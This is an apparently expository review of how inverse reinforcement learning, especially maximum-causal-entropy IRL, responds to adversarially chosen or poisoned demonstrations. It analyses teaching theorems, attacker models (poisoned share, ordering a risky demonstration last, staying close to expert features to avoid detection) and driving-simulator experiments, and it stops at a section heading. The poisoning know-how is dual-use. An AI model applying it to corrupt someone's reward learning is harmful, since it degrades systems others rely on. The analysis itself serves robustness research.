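# Robustness of inverse reinforcement learning to adversarially chosen demonstrations

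## What does the learner take from demonstrations, and what can an attacker change?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) methods use machine learning to infer a reward function, a numerical score for situations and actions, that would explain recorded behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes the reward function and a program looks for behaviour that scores as high as possible. People usually use IRL because the reward function is hard to write by hand. Almost nobody can write a formula for good driving, for example, though most people can drive a car. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes applications including taxi route prediction and helicopter manoeuvres, where researchers learned an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features from recorded flights.

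Each recording, a sequence of states and actions, is a demonstration (or trajectory), and the learner treats it as an example of good behaviour. Most IRL research assumes that demonstrators may make mistakes but act in good faith. Alipanah's (2025) master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, *Vulnerabilities in Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Demonstrations*, drops that assumption because real datasets may come from open or unvetted sources. Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues (2019) proved in *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a well-informed teacher can bring one common kind of learner to a target behaviour with very few demonstrations. They took this as a sign that the learner "is actually brittle to adversarial attacks". They studied helpful teaching and did not test any attacks, so the inference needs checking.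 The first step is to identify which quantities the learner computes from its demonstrations and which of those an outsider can change.

### States, policies and features

IRL describes a task as a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. *A Practitioner's Guide to Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Heim, 2019) uses the example of ships sailing to a port. The states are the cells of a 100-by-100 grid, the actions are the four compass directions, and transition probabilities give the chance of landing in each cell after each action. A ship that steers north may move one or two cells or stay where it is. An MDP also has a distribution over starting states, a reward function and, in most versions, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The IRL learner is given all of this except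 the reward function.

A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Running a policy produces some state-action pairs often and others rarely, and the occupancy measure records how often, with later visits discounted:

ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) · π(a|s) · Σₜ γᵗ · P(sₜ = s)

The factor (1 − γ) makes the values ρ(s, a) sum to one. The policy's expected total reward is the sum over all pairs of ρ(s, a) times the pair's reward, divided by (1 − γ). A single demonstration also has an occupancy measure, computed by counting the pairs it contains.

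Most of the theory assumes that the reward is linear in a list of features φ(s, a), measurable properties of a state and action. The learned reward is then λ·φ(s, a), with one weight in λ for each feature. The car simulator that Kamalaruban and colleagues use has eight features, among them stone, grass, another car or a pedestrian in the current cell. Their teacher's weights include −1 for stone, −5 for another car and −10 for a pedestrian. The expected discounted sum of the features over a trajectory is the policy's feature expectations:

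μ(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ, aₜ) ]

Kamalaruban and colleagues keep the factor (1 − γ) in μ, which only changes the scale. Since the reward is linear, the expected total reward of π is λ·μ(π), so a policy with the same feature expectations as the demonstrator earns the same expected reward, whatever the true weights are. The learner can therefore imitate well without knowing the true reward if it matches the demonstrator's μ.

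### From matched features to a reward

The brittleness claim concerns a learner that uses maximum-causal-entropy IRL (MCE-IRL), which Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey introduced in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010). The derivation here follows Gleave and Toyer's *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), with λ in place of their θ.

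Let μ̂ be the average, over all demonstrations, of the discounted feature totals. The learner looks for a policy with μ(π) = μ̂. This alone settles very little. As Ziebart and colleagues point out, there is usually no strictly optimal policy that meets the requirement, while many randomised policies do. MCE-IRL breaks the tie by taking the policy whose actions are most random, given what the agent knows at each step. The measure of randomness is the causal entropy:

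H(π) = E[ −Σₜ γᵗ log π(aₜ|sₜ) ]

A choice made with certainty adds nothing to this sum, and an even choice between two actions adds log 2, discounted if it comes late. The reason for the tie-break is that the chosen policy should be no more deterministic than the demonstrations require.

The learner now has a constrained maximisation, and the standard treatment is to turn the constraint into a weighted penalty. With one multiplier per feature, the objective becomes

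H(π) + λ·(μ(π) − μ̂)

The multipliers turn out to be the reward weights. For a fixed λ, the term λ·μ(π) is the expected total reward of π under the reward λ·φ, so finding the best π is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem with a bonus for randomness. Its solution satisfies the soft Bellman equations:

Q(s, a) = λ·φ(s, a) + γ · E[ V(s′) ]

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

π(a|s) = exp( Q(s, a) − V(s) )

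Here Q is the value of taking action a in state s, V is the value of being in s, and s′ is the next state. These equations replace the maximum over actions in the ordinary Bellman equations with the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. The resulting soft policy chooses higher-value actions more often, rather than always choosing the highest-value action as a greedy policy does.

It remains to choose λ. Putting the soft policy back into the objective leaves a function of λ alone:

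g(λ) = E[ V(s₀) ] − λ·μ̂

where s₀ is the starting state. The learner minimises g, which is convex, so gradient descent does not get stuck in a false minimum. The gradient is μ(π) − μ̂: the learner's features minus the demonstrated features. The whole algorithm is then a loop. Solve the soft Bellman equations for the current λ, compute the feature expectations of the resulting policy, and update

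λ ← λ − η · (μ(π) − μ̂)

with step size η. If the current policy meets pedestrians more often than the demonstrator did, the weight on pedestrians falls. (Ziebart and colleagues write the gradient with the opposite sign and climb instead of descending.)

With a linear reward and fixed starting states, a learner that fits all its data together uses only the average features of the demonstrations, which appear in g as μ̂. Two datasets with the same average features therefore give the same reward, even if one is genuine and the other is forged. For the eight-feature learner, a dataset of ten thousand car journeys is reduced to eight numbers, and an attacker can do harm only by changing those numbers.

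If the learner also estimates the starting states from the data, an attacker can influence the term E[V(s₀)]. If the reward is non-linear, the gradient weights each state-action pair by the derivative of the reward at the current λ, so the learner depends on more than the plain feature averages. The same algorithm can also be read as a search for the weights under which the recorded actions are most likely. Gleave and Toyer show that this reading and feature matching have the same gradient when the demonstrations follow the environment's true transition probabilities. A finite sample follows those probabilities only approximately, which Gleave and Toyer consider acceptable for large datasets. Forged recordings need not follow them at all, so a program that directly maximises the likelihood of the recorded actions may respond to a forgery differently from one that matches features.

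### A choice between two actions

The smallest case that shows all this has one decision and two actions, "safe" and "risky". Let there be a single feature, equal to 1 for safe and 0 for risky, so that the reward is λ for safe and 0 for risky. The episode then ends. The soft Bellman equations give Q(safe) = λ, Q(risky) = 0 and V = log(exp(λ) + 1), and therefore

P(safe) = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ))

The learner's feature expectation is P(safe), and the demonstrated feature expectation is the fraction of demonstrations that are safe. If that fraction is 99%, the gradient is zero when P(safe) = 0.99, which happens at λ = ln(0.99/0.01) = ln 99 ≈ 4.6.

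If every demonstration were safe, no finite weight would match them, because P(safe) approaches 1 as λ grows but never reaches it. The general theory has the same limitation, because Ziebart and colleagues' proof requires that some policy can produce the demonstrated averages and that every action has nonzero probability. They suggest matching the features within a small tolerance when this fails. Kamalaruban and colleagues instead cap the length of λ.

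The policy the owner finally runs also matters. The soft policy takes the risky action 1% of the time at λ = 4.6 and about 47.5% of the time at λ = 0.1, while the greedy policy never takes it at either value.

### Why the entropy has to be causal

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) describes an earlier method, usually called MaxEnt IRL, that uses a different entropy from MCE-IRL. It defines a probability distribution over complete decision sequences. In a deterministic environment, where each action has one possible result, both methods make the probability of each feasible trajectory proportional to the exponential of its total reward.

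Causal entropy and trajectory entropy differ when outcomes are random. An agent learns an action's outcome only after acting, so causal entropy conditions each action only on what the agent has already seen. Trajectory entropy is causal entropy plus the entropy of the environment's transitions. Maximising it therefore favours some actions merely because their outcomes are uncertain.

Gleave and Toyer give a small example, simplified from Ziebart's doctoral thesis. A long path always reaches the goal, while a shortcut reaches it half the time and otherwise ends in a bad state. The goal is worth 1 and the bad state −100, so the shortcut has an expected reward of −49.5 before discounting. Extending the MaxEnt formula to this case by multiplying in the transition probabilities only halves the weight of a successful shortcut run. A failed run gets almost no weight because the exponential of its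 reward is tiny. If the longer path is discounted strongly enough, the formula therefore favours the shortcut, as though the agent could choose to succeed in exchange for a small penalty.

The 2019 teaching theorem concerns MCE-IRL, while Alipanah's attacks target MaxEnt IRL. Applying a result for one method to the other requires further argument unless the environment is deterministic.

### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

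Maximizing entropy selects one policy, but not always one reward. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it "explains" any demonstration in the classical sense, as Arora and Doshi note. Potential shaping is a less trivial case. It replaces the reward r with r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is any function of the state. The added terms cancel along a trajectory, except at its ends, and the optimal policy stays the same. Gleave and Toyer prove that soft policies are unaffected too. Doubling every reward, by contrast, leaves the greedy policy unchanged but alters the soft one. In the two-action example, it raises λ from 4.6 to 9.2 and cuts the soft policy's risky choices from one in a hundred to about one in ten thousand.

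The distance between the learned weights and the true ones is a poor measure of the harm an attack does. An attack may move λ a long way in a direction that doesn't change behaviour. Arora and Doshi also warn that two rewards can agree almost everywhere and still lead to considerably different policies. Counting the states in which two policies differ is not much better, since one wrong action in a critical state can make the task fail. Arora and Doshi recommend comparing the values of the learned policy and the expert's policy under the true reward. Kamalaruban and colleagues use the gap in expected reward as one of their two success measures, and Alipanah reports the average return of the policy that the learner's owner finally deploys.

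Ambiguity in the reward can also have no effect until the environment changes. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that a shaped reward that gives the right behaviour in the training environment can give the wrong behaviour once the transition probabilities change. A test in the original environment would miss the fault, whether it arose by chance or an attacker caused it.

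### Batch and sequential learners

The loop described above is for a batch learner, which has all the demonstrations before it starts. In Heim's version, the learner computes μ̂ once and keeps it fixed throughout training, so shuffling the dataset doesn't change what it learns.

Kamalaruban and colleagues study a sequential learner, which receives demonstrations one at a time and takes a single gradient step on each:

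λₜ₊₁ = λₜ − ηₜ · (μ(πₜ) − μ(demonstration t))

followed by a projection that keeps λ within its length limit. The learner computes μ(πₜ) from the same starting state as the demonstration, so whoever picks the starting state also decides in which situation the comparison takes place. Other designs sit between the extremes. The learner in *Interaction-limited Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) takes a small batch at each step. *Interactively Teaching an Inverse Reinforcement Learner with Limited Feedback* (2023) describes a teacher that runs IRL on its student's trajectories and makes many gradient steps on each new one, at the risk, if trajectories are short, of overfitting to the latest.

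The order of demonstrations affects what a sequential learner learns. In the two-action example, suppose the learner starts at λ = 0, takes steps of size 1, and sees 99 safe demonstrations and one risky one. If the risky one comes first, the learner ends up taking the risky action about 1.0% of the time, close to the batch answer. If it comes last, the learner takes the risky action about 2.7% of the time. This is because near λ = 4.6 the policy already chooses the safe action 99% of the time, so another safe demonstration raises λ by only 0.01, while a risky one lowers it by 0.99. Demonstrations that are unlikely under the current policy move the weights most, so an attacker who controls the order can increase the effect of a risky demonstration by placing it last.

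### The attacker's choices

Attackers on such a learner differ in whether they add demonstrations or replace honest ones, whether they control the order, how much they know, what they want, and whether they need to avoid detection. Published results differ on nearly all of these points, and a result for one kind of attacker can be quite uninformative about another.

An attacker who adds 10 poisoned demonstrations to 100 honest ones holds a poisoned share δ of 10/110, about 9.1%. Replacing 10 of the 100 gives a share of exactly 10% and also destroys evidence, possibly the most informative part of it. If the replaced demonstrations were typical ones, the batch learner sees the same kind of mixture in both cases:

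μ̂ = (1 − δ) · μ(honest) + δ · μ(poisoned)

Alipanah's attacker works this way but controls only a limited share of the demonstrations. In the 2019 theorem, the teacher supplies every demonstration, which amounts to δ = 1. That teacher also controls their order, which gives no advantage against a batch learner, and chooses each new demonstration after looking at the learner's current state.

How much the teacher or attacker is assumed to know about the learner differs between studies. Kamalaruban and colleagues' omniscient teacher knows the learner's current weights, step size and update rule. Their "blackbox" teacher knows none of these and estimates the learner's policy by testing it. In their experiments, it asks the learner for five runs from each starting state after every five demonstrations. Alipanah assumes a fully informed adversary and lists this as a limitation. In both studies,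 the demonstrations come from running an actual policy in the environment, which gives the attacker less freedom than editing the data files would. Kamalaruban and colleagues' teacher, for example, may select among possible runs but may not invent one.

Alipanah's attacker aims for general harm by looking for a policy that earns as little true reward as possible. Other attackers might want one particular behaviour, such as a delivery robot always passing a certain shop, and care little about the rest. That is closer to what the 2019 teacher does, which is to aim at a specific λ.

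The need to avoid detection limits the attacker. Alipanah models it with a similarity bound, r here, on the distance between the attacker's and the expert's feature expectations. The thesis describes a tension between looking like the expert and pulling the reward away from the expert's. The tension is clear for a batch learner with a linear reward, because the learner uses only the feature expectations, which r keeps close to the expert's, so their average can shift by at most δ·r.

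A single malicious demonstration may look identical to an honest mistake, but malicious and honest errors add up differently. MCE-IRL is designed to cope with some honest error, since its soft policy treats suboptimal actions as random mistakes. Ziebart and colleagues tested this in 2010 with five noisy recordings of a simulated helicopter trying to hover. A competing method did poorly because no reward made the noisy flight optimal. Maximum causal entropy learned a cost whose optimal controller did at least as well as the demonstrations, and often better. But honest errors tend to be scattered, so they partly cancel in an average over many features, whereas an attacker makes all the errors point the same way. This is why Alipanah compares malicious demonstrations with an equal amount of random noise, and why tolerance of honest error is weak evidence of tolerance of attacks.

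Two results in this literature offer less protection against poisoned demonstrations than their wording suggests. Ziebart and colleagues prove that the maximum-causal-entropy policy minimises the worst-case prediction loss when an opponent chooses the demonstrator's true behaviour, provided that behaviour matches the demonstrated feature averages. A poisoner changes those averages, so the guarantee does not apply. In adversarial IRL (AIRL), the method of Fu and colleagues, a classifier called the discriminator is trained to tell the expert's state-action pairs from those of the current policy, and the policy is trained to make it misclassify them. The classifier's output supplies the reward. Both opponents are parts of the owner's own program. The "robust" in the paper's title refers to rewards that still work after the environment's dynamics change, and the method treats all demonstrations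 as genuine expert behaviour, including any that an attacker has planted.

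## How quickly can chosen demonstrations steer the learner?

The brittleness claim rests on a theorem about the sequential learner, which takes one gradient step after each demonstration. Kamalaruban and colleagues ask how many demonstrations a helpful teacher must show before this learner earns almost as much reward as the teacher. Under their conditions, the number grows only with the logarithm of the accuracy, so a tenfold improvement in accuracy requires a handful of extra demonstrations.

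The teacher changes the learner's behaviour indirectly, by steering its weights. It picks a target weight vector λ* whose soft policy earns nearly as much reward as the teacher's own policy, then chooses demonstrations that move the learner's weights towards λ*. The speed depends on the set of demonstrations available to the teacher, and the theorem's most demanding condition concerns this set.

### How the teacher picks a demonstration

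Suppose the teacher shows a demonstration ξ that begins in state s, and write g = μ(πₜ, s) − μ(ξ) for the gradient in the learner's update. Expanding the square gives the new distance to the target:

‖λₜ₊₁ − λ*‖² = ‖λₜ − λ*‖² + η²‖g‖² − 2η (λₜ − λ*)·g

The projection that caps the length of λ cannot increase this distance, because the target itself respects the cap.

The teacher cannot change the first term on the right. OmniTeacher, the algorithm for the omniscient teacher, searches every run that the teacher's policy could produce from any starting state and shows the one that minimizes the other two terms. The search is greedy because it optimizes only the next demonstration and does not plan a sequence.

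Liu, Dai and colleagues (2017) had used the same rule in *Iterative Machine Teaching* to teach regression and classification. They call ‖g‖² the difficulty of an example and (λₜ − λ*)·g its usefulness, so the teacher prefers examples that are useful but easy. Difficulty matters more when the learner takes large steps, because a large gradient can then overshoot the target. They don't claim the greedy rule is optimal. Finding the best sequence of T examples from a pool of n would mean comparing nᵀ sequences.

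An ideal demonstration would finish the lesson at once. Setting λₜ₊₁ equal to λ* in the update shows what its features would have to be:

μ(ideal) = μ(πₜ, s) − (λₜ − λ*)/η

Usually no such demonstration exists. In the two-action example, a learner at λ = 0 takes the safe action half the time. To reach λ* = 4.6 in one step of size 1, it would need a demonstration whose "safe" feature equals 0.5 + 4.6 = 5.1, but in real demonstrations this feature is either 0 or 1.

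Kamalaruban and colleagues therefore ask for something weaker, which they call richness. At every step, the teacher must have a demonstration whose features satisfy

μ(ξ) = μ(πₜ, s) − βₜ(λₜ − λ*) + eₜ

where βₜ lies between 0 and 1/ηₜ and the error eₜ is no longer than Δmax. The βₜ term is the push in the right direction, and eₜ is everything else the demonstration does to the weights. The smallest value of ηₜβₜ over the whole lesson is β, the fraction of the remaining distance that each demonstration is sure to remove, leaving errors aside.

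Liu and colleagues' proofs of an exponential speed-up depend on how much freedom the teacher has. They prove it for a teacher who can invent any example up to a certain size. They also prove a version for a teacher with a fixed pool of examples, but that teacher may multiply an example's features by any number that keeps it within the size limit, and the pool must contain an example pointing roughly in every direction the lesson needs. An IRL teacher cannot rescale a recorded drive, so it resembles the teacher with a fixed pool and no rescaling that Liu and colleagues mostly used in their experiments. That teacher still taught faster than random ordering on artificial data and handwritten digits, but the exponential theorems do not cover it.

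### Why the answer is a logarithm

Substituting the richness condition into the update gives

λₜ₊₁ − λ* = (1 − ηₜβₜ)(λₜ − λ*) + ηₜeₜ

Without errors, each demonstration multiplies the distance to the target by at most 1 − β. After T demonstrations, a starting distance D has shrunk to at most (1 − β)ᵀD. To bring it below a tolerance ε′, the teacher needs

T = log(D/ε′) / log(1/(1 − β))

With β = 0.5 every demonstration halves the distance, and a tolerance ten times smaller costs only 3.3 more demonstrations. This is Lemma 1 in the paper: the weights come within ε′ of the target after O(log 1/ε′) demonstrations. To allow for errors, the proof gives half of ε′ to the distance still left and half to the accumulated errors, which leads to the requirement

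Δmax = ε′²β² / (4η[4(1 − β)z + 1])

where z is the cap on the length of λ and η is the largest step size.

Close weights must also lead to similar rewards, which is the subject of Lemma 2. If two weight vectors are a distance x apart, the learned rewards differ by at most m·x in any state, where m is √d for d linear features of size at most 1. Over time these differences build up, so the Q values of the two soft policies can differ by m·x/(1 − γ). That limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policies, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Pinsker's inequality then turns the divergence into a limit on the difference in action probabilities, at the price of a square root. Finally, slightly different actions lead the two policies into different states, and summing the rewards over time adds up the effect, which brings in two more factors of 1/(1 −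 γ). The result is

|value(λ) − value(λ′)| ≤ R · √( 8m‖λ − λ′‖ / (1 − γ)⁵ )

with R the largest true reward.

Theorem 1 joins the two lemmas. The learner must be able to represent the task: some λ* within the cap has a soft policy worth within ε/2 of the teacher's policy. The teacher must know that λ*. And the demonstrations must be rich enough for the tolerance

ε′ = (1 − γ)⁵ε² / (32mR²)

The learner's expected reward then comes within ε of the teacher's after O(log 1/ε) demonstrations. Because ε′ shrinks with the square of ε, shrinking this gap tenfold takes about 6.6 extra demonstrations at β = 0.5 rather than 3.3.

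### What the constants require

With a discount of 0.9, eight features between 0 and 1, and a maximum reward of 1, total reward can reach 10. Setting ε = 0.1 therefore allows an error of 1% of the maximum total. The tolerance on the weights is then 0.1⁵ × 0.1² / (32 × √8), or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁹.

With a weight cap of 10, the learner starts at most 20 away from the target, and reducing that distance to 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ takes 34.1 halvings. Reserving half the tolerance for errors adds one more, for a total of 35.1, so the proof needs only 36 demonstrations.

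The richness condition is far harder to meet. With β = 0.5 and step size 1, Δmax is 3.6 × 10⁻²¹, so every demonstration would have to match the desired features to about twenty decimal places. Double-precision arithmetic keeps about sixteen digits, so checking the condition would require special software.

At the start of the lesson, a step size of 1 is also too small to halve the distance to the target. In the paper's normalisation, each of the eight feature expectations lies between 0 and 1, so g can never be longer than √8, about 2.8. Halving a distance of 20 means moving the weights by 10, which would need a step size of at least 3.5 and tighten Δmax further to about 10⁻²¹. With step size 1, the learner can halve the distance only when it is within about 5.7 of the target. This adds few demonstrations, since in the best case six steps of length 2.8 bring the learner within that range.

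Much of the severity comes from how the proof handles its inequalities, and two changes remove most of it. The proof of Lemma 1 works with squared distances and takes the square root at the end, which turns a tiny error into a much larger one. Applying the triangle inequality directly to the update shows that the errors add up to at most ηΔmax/β, so Δmax only has to be as small as ε′β/(2η). The square root in Lemma 2 is also avoidable. Just before its last step, the proof bounds the divergence by an expression that contains the difference in action probabilities. Combining that bound with Pinsker's inequality shows that the difference in value is at most 4mR‖λ − λ′‖/(1 − γ)³, which is proportional to the distance between the weights.

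| Quantity (β = 0.5, step size 1, starting distance 20) | Published proof | Tighter inequalities |
|---|---|---|
| Weights must come within | 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 4.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Demonstrations | 36 | 24 |
| Largest error allowed per demonstration | 3.6 × 10⁻²¹ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

Recorded behaviour is unlikely to provide even one-in-a-million precision. In the driving simulator that Kamalaruban and colleagues use for their experiments, each road is two cells wide and ten long, so a car starting in a fixed cell can follow at most 2⁹ = 512 paths. Forty roads give about 20,000 paths, and the teacher may use only those that its own policy would take. The richness condition almost certainly fails there, because at every step of the lesson it requires one of these paths to lie within a millionth of a particular line in eight-dimensional space.

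Teaching can still work when the errors are larger than the theorem allows. The weights approach the target at the same rate until they are about ηΔmax/β away, and then they stall. With errors of 0.01, β = 0.5 and step size 1, that distance is 0.02. At that distance the theorem no longer gives a useful guarantee about reward, because even the tighter bound permits a difference in value of 226, while no two policies in this task can differ by more than 20. Actual behaviour is often much less sensitive to errors in the weights than the bound implies. In the two-action example, an error of 0.01 in the weight near λ = 4.6 changes the chance of a risky action by about one in ten thousand.

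The same example shows another limit that the O(log 1/ε) notation hides. Let the true reward be 1 for the safe action and 0 for the risky one. The teacher's optimal policy then always takes the safe action, so the teacher has only one kind of demonstration to show. Starting from λ = 0 with step size 1, the learner needs about 100 safe demonstrations to bring its risky actions down to 1%, and about 1,000 to reach 0.1%. The number grows in proportion to 1/ε, even though the teacher knows everything about the learner and every demonstration moves the learner in exactly the right direction. Each demonstration has less effect as the learner improves, so β shrinks along with ε. The theorem remains true because its constant contains β, but the teacher can achieve the logarithmic rate only if it has demonstrations that keep β from shrinking toward zero.

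The count also excludes the teacher's own work. For linear rewards, Kamalaruban and colleagues show that the teacher can find a suitable λ* by running ordinary MCE-IRL on a large sample of its own behaviour. With the constants above, true weights of length 1 and 95% confidence, their formula gives a sufficient sample of about 3.7 million demonstrations. The bound is pessimistic, and a teacher with a simulator can generate these demonstrations privately. Still, the few demonstrations shown to the learner carry information that the teacher has already extracted from the task.

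### The driving simulator

Kamalaruban and colleagues tested their teachers on a simulated car that always moves forward and can steer left, right or straight ahead. The simulator has nine types of road (the paper calls each road a "lane"). Some are nearly empty, some are crowded, and others have stones, grass, pedestrians, police or a lane for high-occupancy vehicles. The main experiment uses five roads of each of eight types, for a total of 40 roads and 800 states. Before teaching begins, the learner trains on four of the types and can already avoid cars and stones. It still has to learn to avoid grass, keep its distance from pedestrians and stay out of the high-occupancy lane.

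The omniscient teacher competes with two others. A random teacher draws a starting state and a run of the teacher's policy by chance. BBoxTeacher, the black-box teacher, looks for the road where the learner loses the most. From its test runs it estimates the learner's occupancy measure ρ̂, and it then shows the demonstration that maximises

| Σ ( ρ̂(s, a) − ρ(s, a) ) · R(s, a) |

where ρ is the occupancy measure of the demonstration and R is the true reward. "Black box" describes only its view of the learner, since it needs the true reward function. With 40 starting states, its tests add up to 200 runs for every five demonstrations.

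Averaged over ten runs, OmniTeacher brought the weights to λ* fastest, and BBoxTeacher was slower but clearly faster than the random teacher. The ranking on reward was less consistent, and BBoxTeacher reduced the gap faster than OmniTeacher on roads with a high-occupancy lane. Kamalaruban and colleagues plausibly suggest that this is because BBoxTeacher directly targets the roads where the learner is losing reward, while OmniTeacher targets the distance between weights. BBoxTeacher also spent most of its demonstrations on roads that required skills the learner lacked. It showed these in blocks of five from one type because it updated its estimate of the learner only every fifth step. The paper reports these results as curves, so it gives no exact speed-up, and it does not test whether the number of demonstrations grows logarithmically.

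A further experiment changes the reward so that no linear function can express it. The high-occupancy lane is now worth +1, but driving there incurs a penalty of 5 when police are present. When the learner used a linear reward, neither the random teacher nor BBoxTeacher made progress on these roads. BBoxTeacher did worse than random overall because it kept choosing the road with the largest gap, which the learner could not close, and neglected roads on which teaching would have helped. Giving the learner a reward that includes the square of a weighted sum of features, and therefore products such as "high-occupancy lane and police", solved the problem, and BBoxTeacher again beat the random teacher by a wide margin.

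### Teachers that know less about the learner

Later work removed the need to know the learner's update rule. In *Curriculum Design for Teaching via Demonstrations* (Yengera, Devidze and colleagues, 2021), the teacher sees the learner's policy but not its weights, step size or gradient. It shows the demonstration that is most likely under its own policy relative to the learner's, as measured by the product of the ratios π(teacher)/π(learner) over the demonstration's actions.

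This simple rule works because, in a deterministic environment with a linear reward, the MaxEnt model makes a trajectory's probability proportional to exp(λ·μ(ξ)). The log ratio of its probabilities under λ* and λₜ is therefore (λ* − λₜ)·μ(ξ), which is the usefulness term in OmniTeacher's rule, plus a constant. The teacher can compute this ratio from the two policies. The simple rule omits OmniTeacher's difficulty term, which matters little when steps are small. Yengera and colleagues prove that the weights again converge in a logarithmic number of steps, with a constant that again depends on how rich the available demonstrations are.

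They also found a case where knowing more didn't help. On a version of the driving simulator with a non-linear reward, their teacher outperformed the omniscient one, which did poorly with a learner that had already mastered four types of road. A learner with a non-linear reward no longer solves a convex problem, so dragging it towards one fixed set of weights isn't necessarily a good way to improve its behaviour. Their teacher did about as well as BBoxTeacher, without needing the true reward. It stayed competitive when it checked the learner's policy only every 40 steps. (In these experiments one step hands over all the demonstrations from a chosen starting state, so the steps don't count single demonstrations.)

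*Interaction-limited Inverse Reinforcement Learning* discusses another way to order demonstrations, self-paced learning, in which the learner picks its own examples and takes only those whose loss is below a threshold. Such a learner would reject many of the demonstrations it finds unlikely, which Yengera and colleagues' teacher prefers to show.

*Interactively Teaching an Inverse Reinforcement Learner with Limited Feedback* restricts the teacher much more. After each demonstration, the teacher sees only one run by the learner, from a starting state the teacher picks. The teacher infers a policy from that run and applies Yengera and colleagues' rule to it. The experiment uses the same 40 roads with a linear reward, starts from random weights and averages over 16 repetitions. The numbers below show how many demonstrations it took for the gap in expected reward to fall to a given size.

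| Teacher | Gap of 2 | Gap of 1 | Gap of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows random demonstrations | 16 | 36 | 96 |
| One learner run per step, standard inference methods | 31 | 54 | 102 |
| One learner run per step, from a random start | 13 | 25 | 49 |
| One learner run per step, from a chosen start | 8 | 19 | 46 |
| Sees the learner's exact policy | 5 | 11 | 27 |

Full knowledge of the policy makes teaching 3.2 to 3.6 times faster than random selection, and one well-chosen run per step makes it roughly twice as fast. These gains are useful but far from exponential. The best-informed teacher needs 6 more demonstrations to reduce the gap from 2 to 1 and 16 more to reduce it from 1 to 0.5, whereas an exponential improvement would take the same number for each halving. The learner in this test is a behavioural cloner, which copies actions directly instead of inferring a reward, so the figures don't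 contradict the theorem for MCE-IRL. They are the only exact counts among these driving experiments.

The second row shows that a poor estimate of the learner can be worse than none. The teacher in that row pooled all the runs it had seen as if they came from one fixed policy, although the learner changed with every lesson. This teacher started well but then fell behind the one that picked demonstrations at random.

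### Choosing the whole set in advance

A teacher who cannot watch the learner can still choose a good set of demonstrations. *Interactively Teaching an Inverse Reinforcement Learner with Limited Feedback* summarises methods for this by Cakmak and Lopes (2012) and Brown and Niekum (2019). Both treat a demonstration as a set of constraints on the reward. If an expert turns left, turning left must have been worth at least as much as turning right, which rules out every reward weight vector that implies otherwise. Geometrically, each demonstrated action cuts the space of weights in two and leaves only one half.

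Cakmak and Lopes's teacher repeatedly adds the demonstration that leaves the smallest region of possible reward weights. Brown and Niekum's algorithm, Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT), looks for the smallest set of demonstrations that leaves exactly those weights for which the expert's policy is optimal. Finding this set is a set-cover problem, so SCOT uses a greedy approximation.

These methods measure success by how far the demonstrations narrow down the reward in principle, regardless of the learner's algorithm. A small set that logically determines the reward may do little for a learner that takes one gradient step per demonstration. In Yengera and colleagues' driving tests, SCOT did no better than random demonstrations. SCOT is suited to a learner that takes in the full set and reasons about the constraints it places on the reward, which MCE-IRL does not do even in batch form.

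*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) extends the set-cover approach to several environments and several kinds of feedback. If one environment leaves the reward ambiguous, another in which actions have different results may clarify it. The paper's algorithm chooses both the environments and the feedback, and it produced rewards that worked better in new environments than those from uniform teaching with the same budget. Comparisons between behaviours narrowed the possible rewards most when data was unlimited, but demonstrations narrowed them more per query when the budget was tight.

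People make such choices without any algorithm. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026; first presented in 2016) compared people performing a task with people trying to teach it. In two experiments, participants changed their behaviour when teaching, in line with a Bayesian model of what would inform an observer. Standard IRL algorithms also learned better from the teaching demonstrations, even though they assume that the demonstrator is simply doing the task. Well-chosen demonstrations can therefore help even a learner that doesn't account for how they were chosen.

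### Convergence without a teacher

Papers on IRL algorithms usually report much slower rates, but they count something else. Renard, Schlaginhaufen and colleagues (2024), in *Convergence of a model-free entropy-regularized inverse reinforcement learning algorithm*, study a learner that doesn't know the transition probabilities and has to explore a simulator. It alternates between one approximate policy improvement and one gradient step on the reward. The number of simulator samples it needs to find a reward under which the expert is nearly optimal grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, so reducing the error tenfold takes a hundred times as many samples. For a policy whose action probabilities are close to the expert's in every state, the number grows with the inverse fourth power, so the same reduction takes ten thousand times as many.

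Those samples are the learner's own moves in the simulator. The expert's demonstrations are a fixed dataset, and Renard and colleagues' bound for the reward depends on their length but not their number. Kamalaruban and colleagues' learner does not need to explore, because it knows the transition probabilities and solves the soft Bellman equations completely after every demonstration. In the worked example, it therefore solves 36 full planning problems for its 36 demonstrations, and the teaching theorem does not count this computation. According to Renard and colleagues, an earlier analysis by Zeng and colleagues (2022) counts iterations of an algorithm with exact policy updates and also finds inverse-square growth. None of these rates measures how many more demonstrations a learner needs when nobody selects them.

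The appendix of the teaching paper allows a closer comparison of chosen and random demonstrations, because the formula that the teacher uses to compute its target also applies to a learner that fits a batch of randomly drawn demonstrations. With the same constants as before and 95% confidence, about 920,000 random demonstrations are enough for a gap of 0.1, compared with 36 from an omniscient teacher whose demonstrations satisfy the richness condition. Both numbers are upper bounds, and demonstrations that satisfy the richness condition may not exist.

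## Does quick steering show that the learner is easy to poison?

Kamalaruban and colleagues mention poisoning only in their conclusions, where they write that the fast convergence of their teacher "suggests that the MCE-IRL learner is actually brittle to adversarial attacks". They give no further argument and leave the design of a robust learner to future work. There is a good case for this inference, but their teacher supplies every demonstration, chooses the order, sees the learner's weights and teaches a learner that takes large steps. Few attackers would have all these advantages.

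### A teacher with a harmful target

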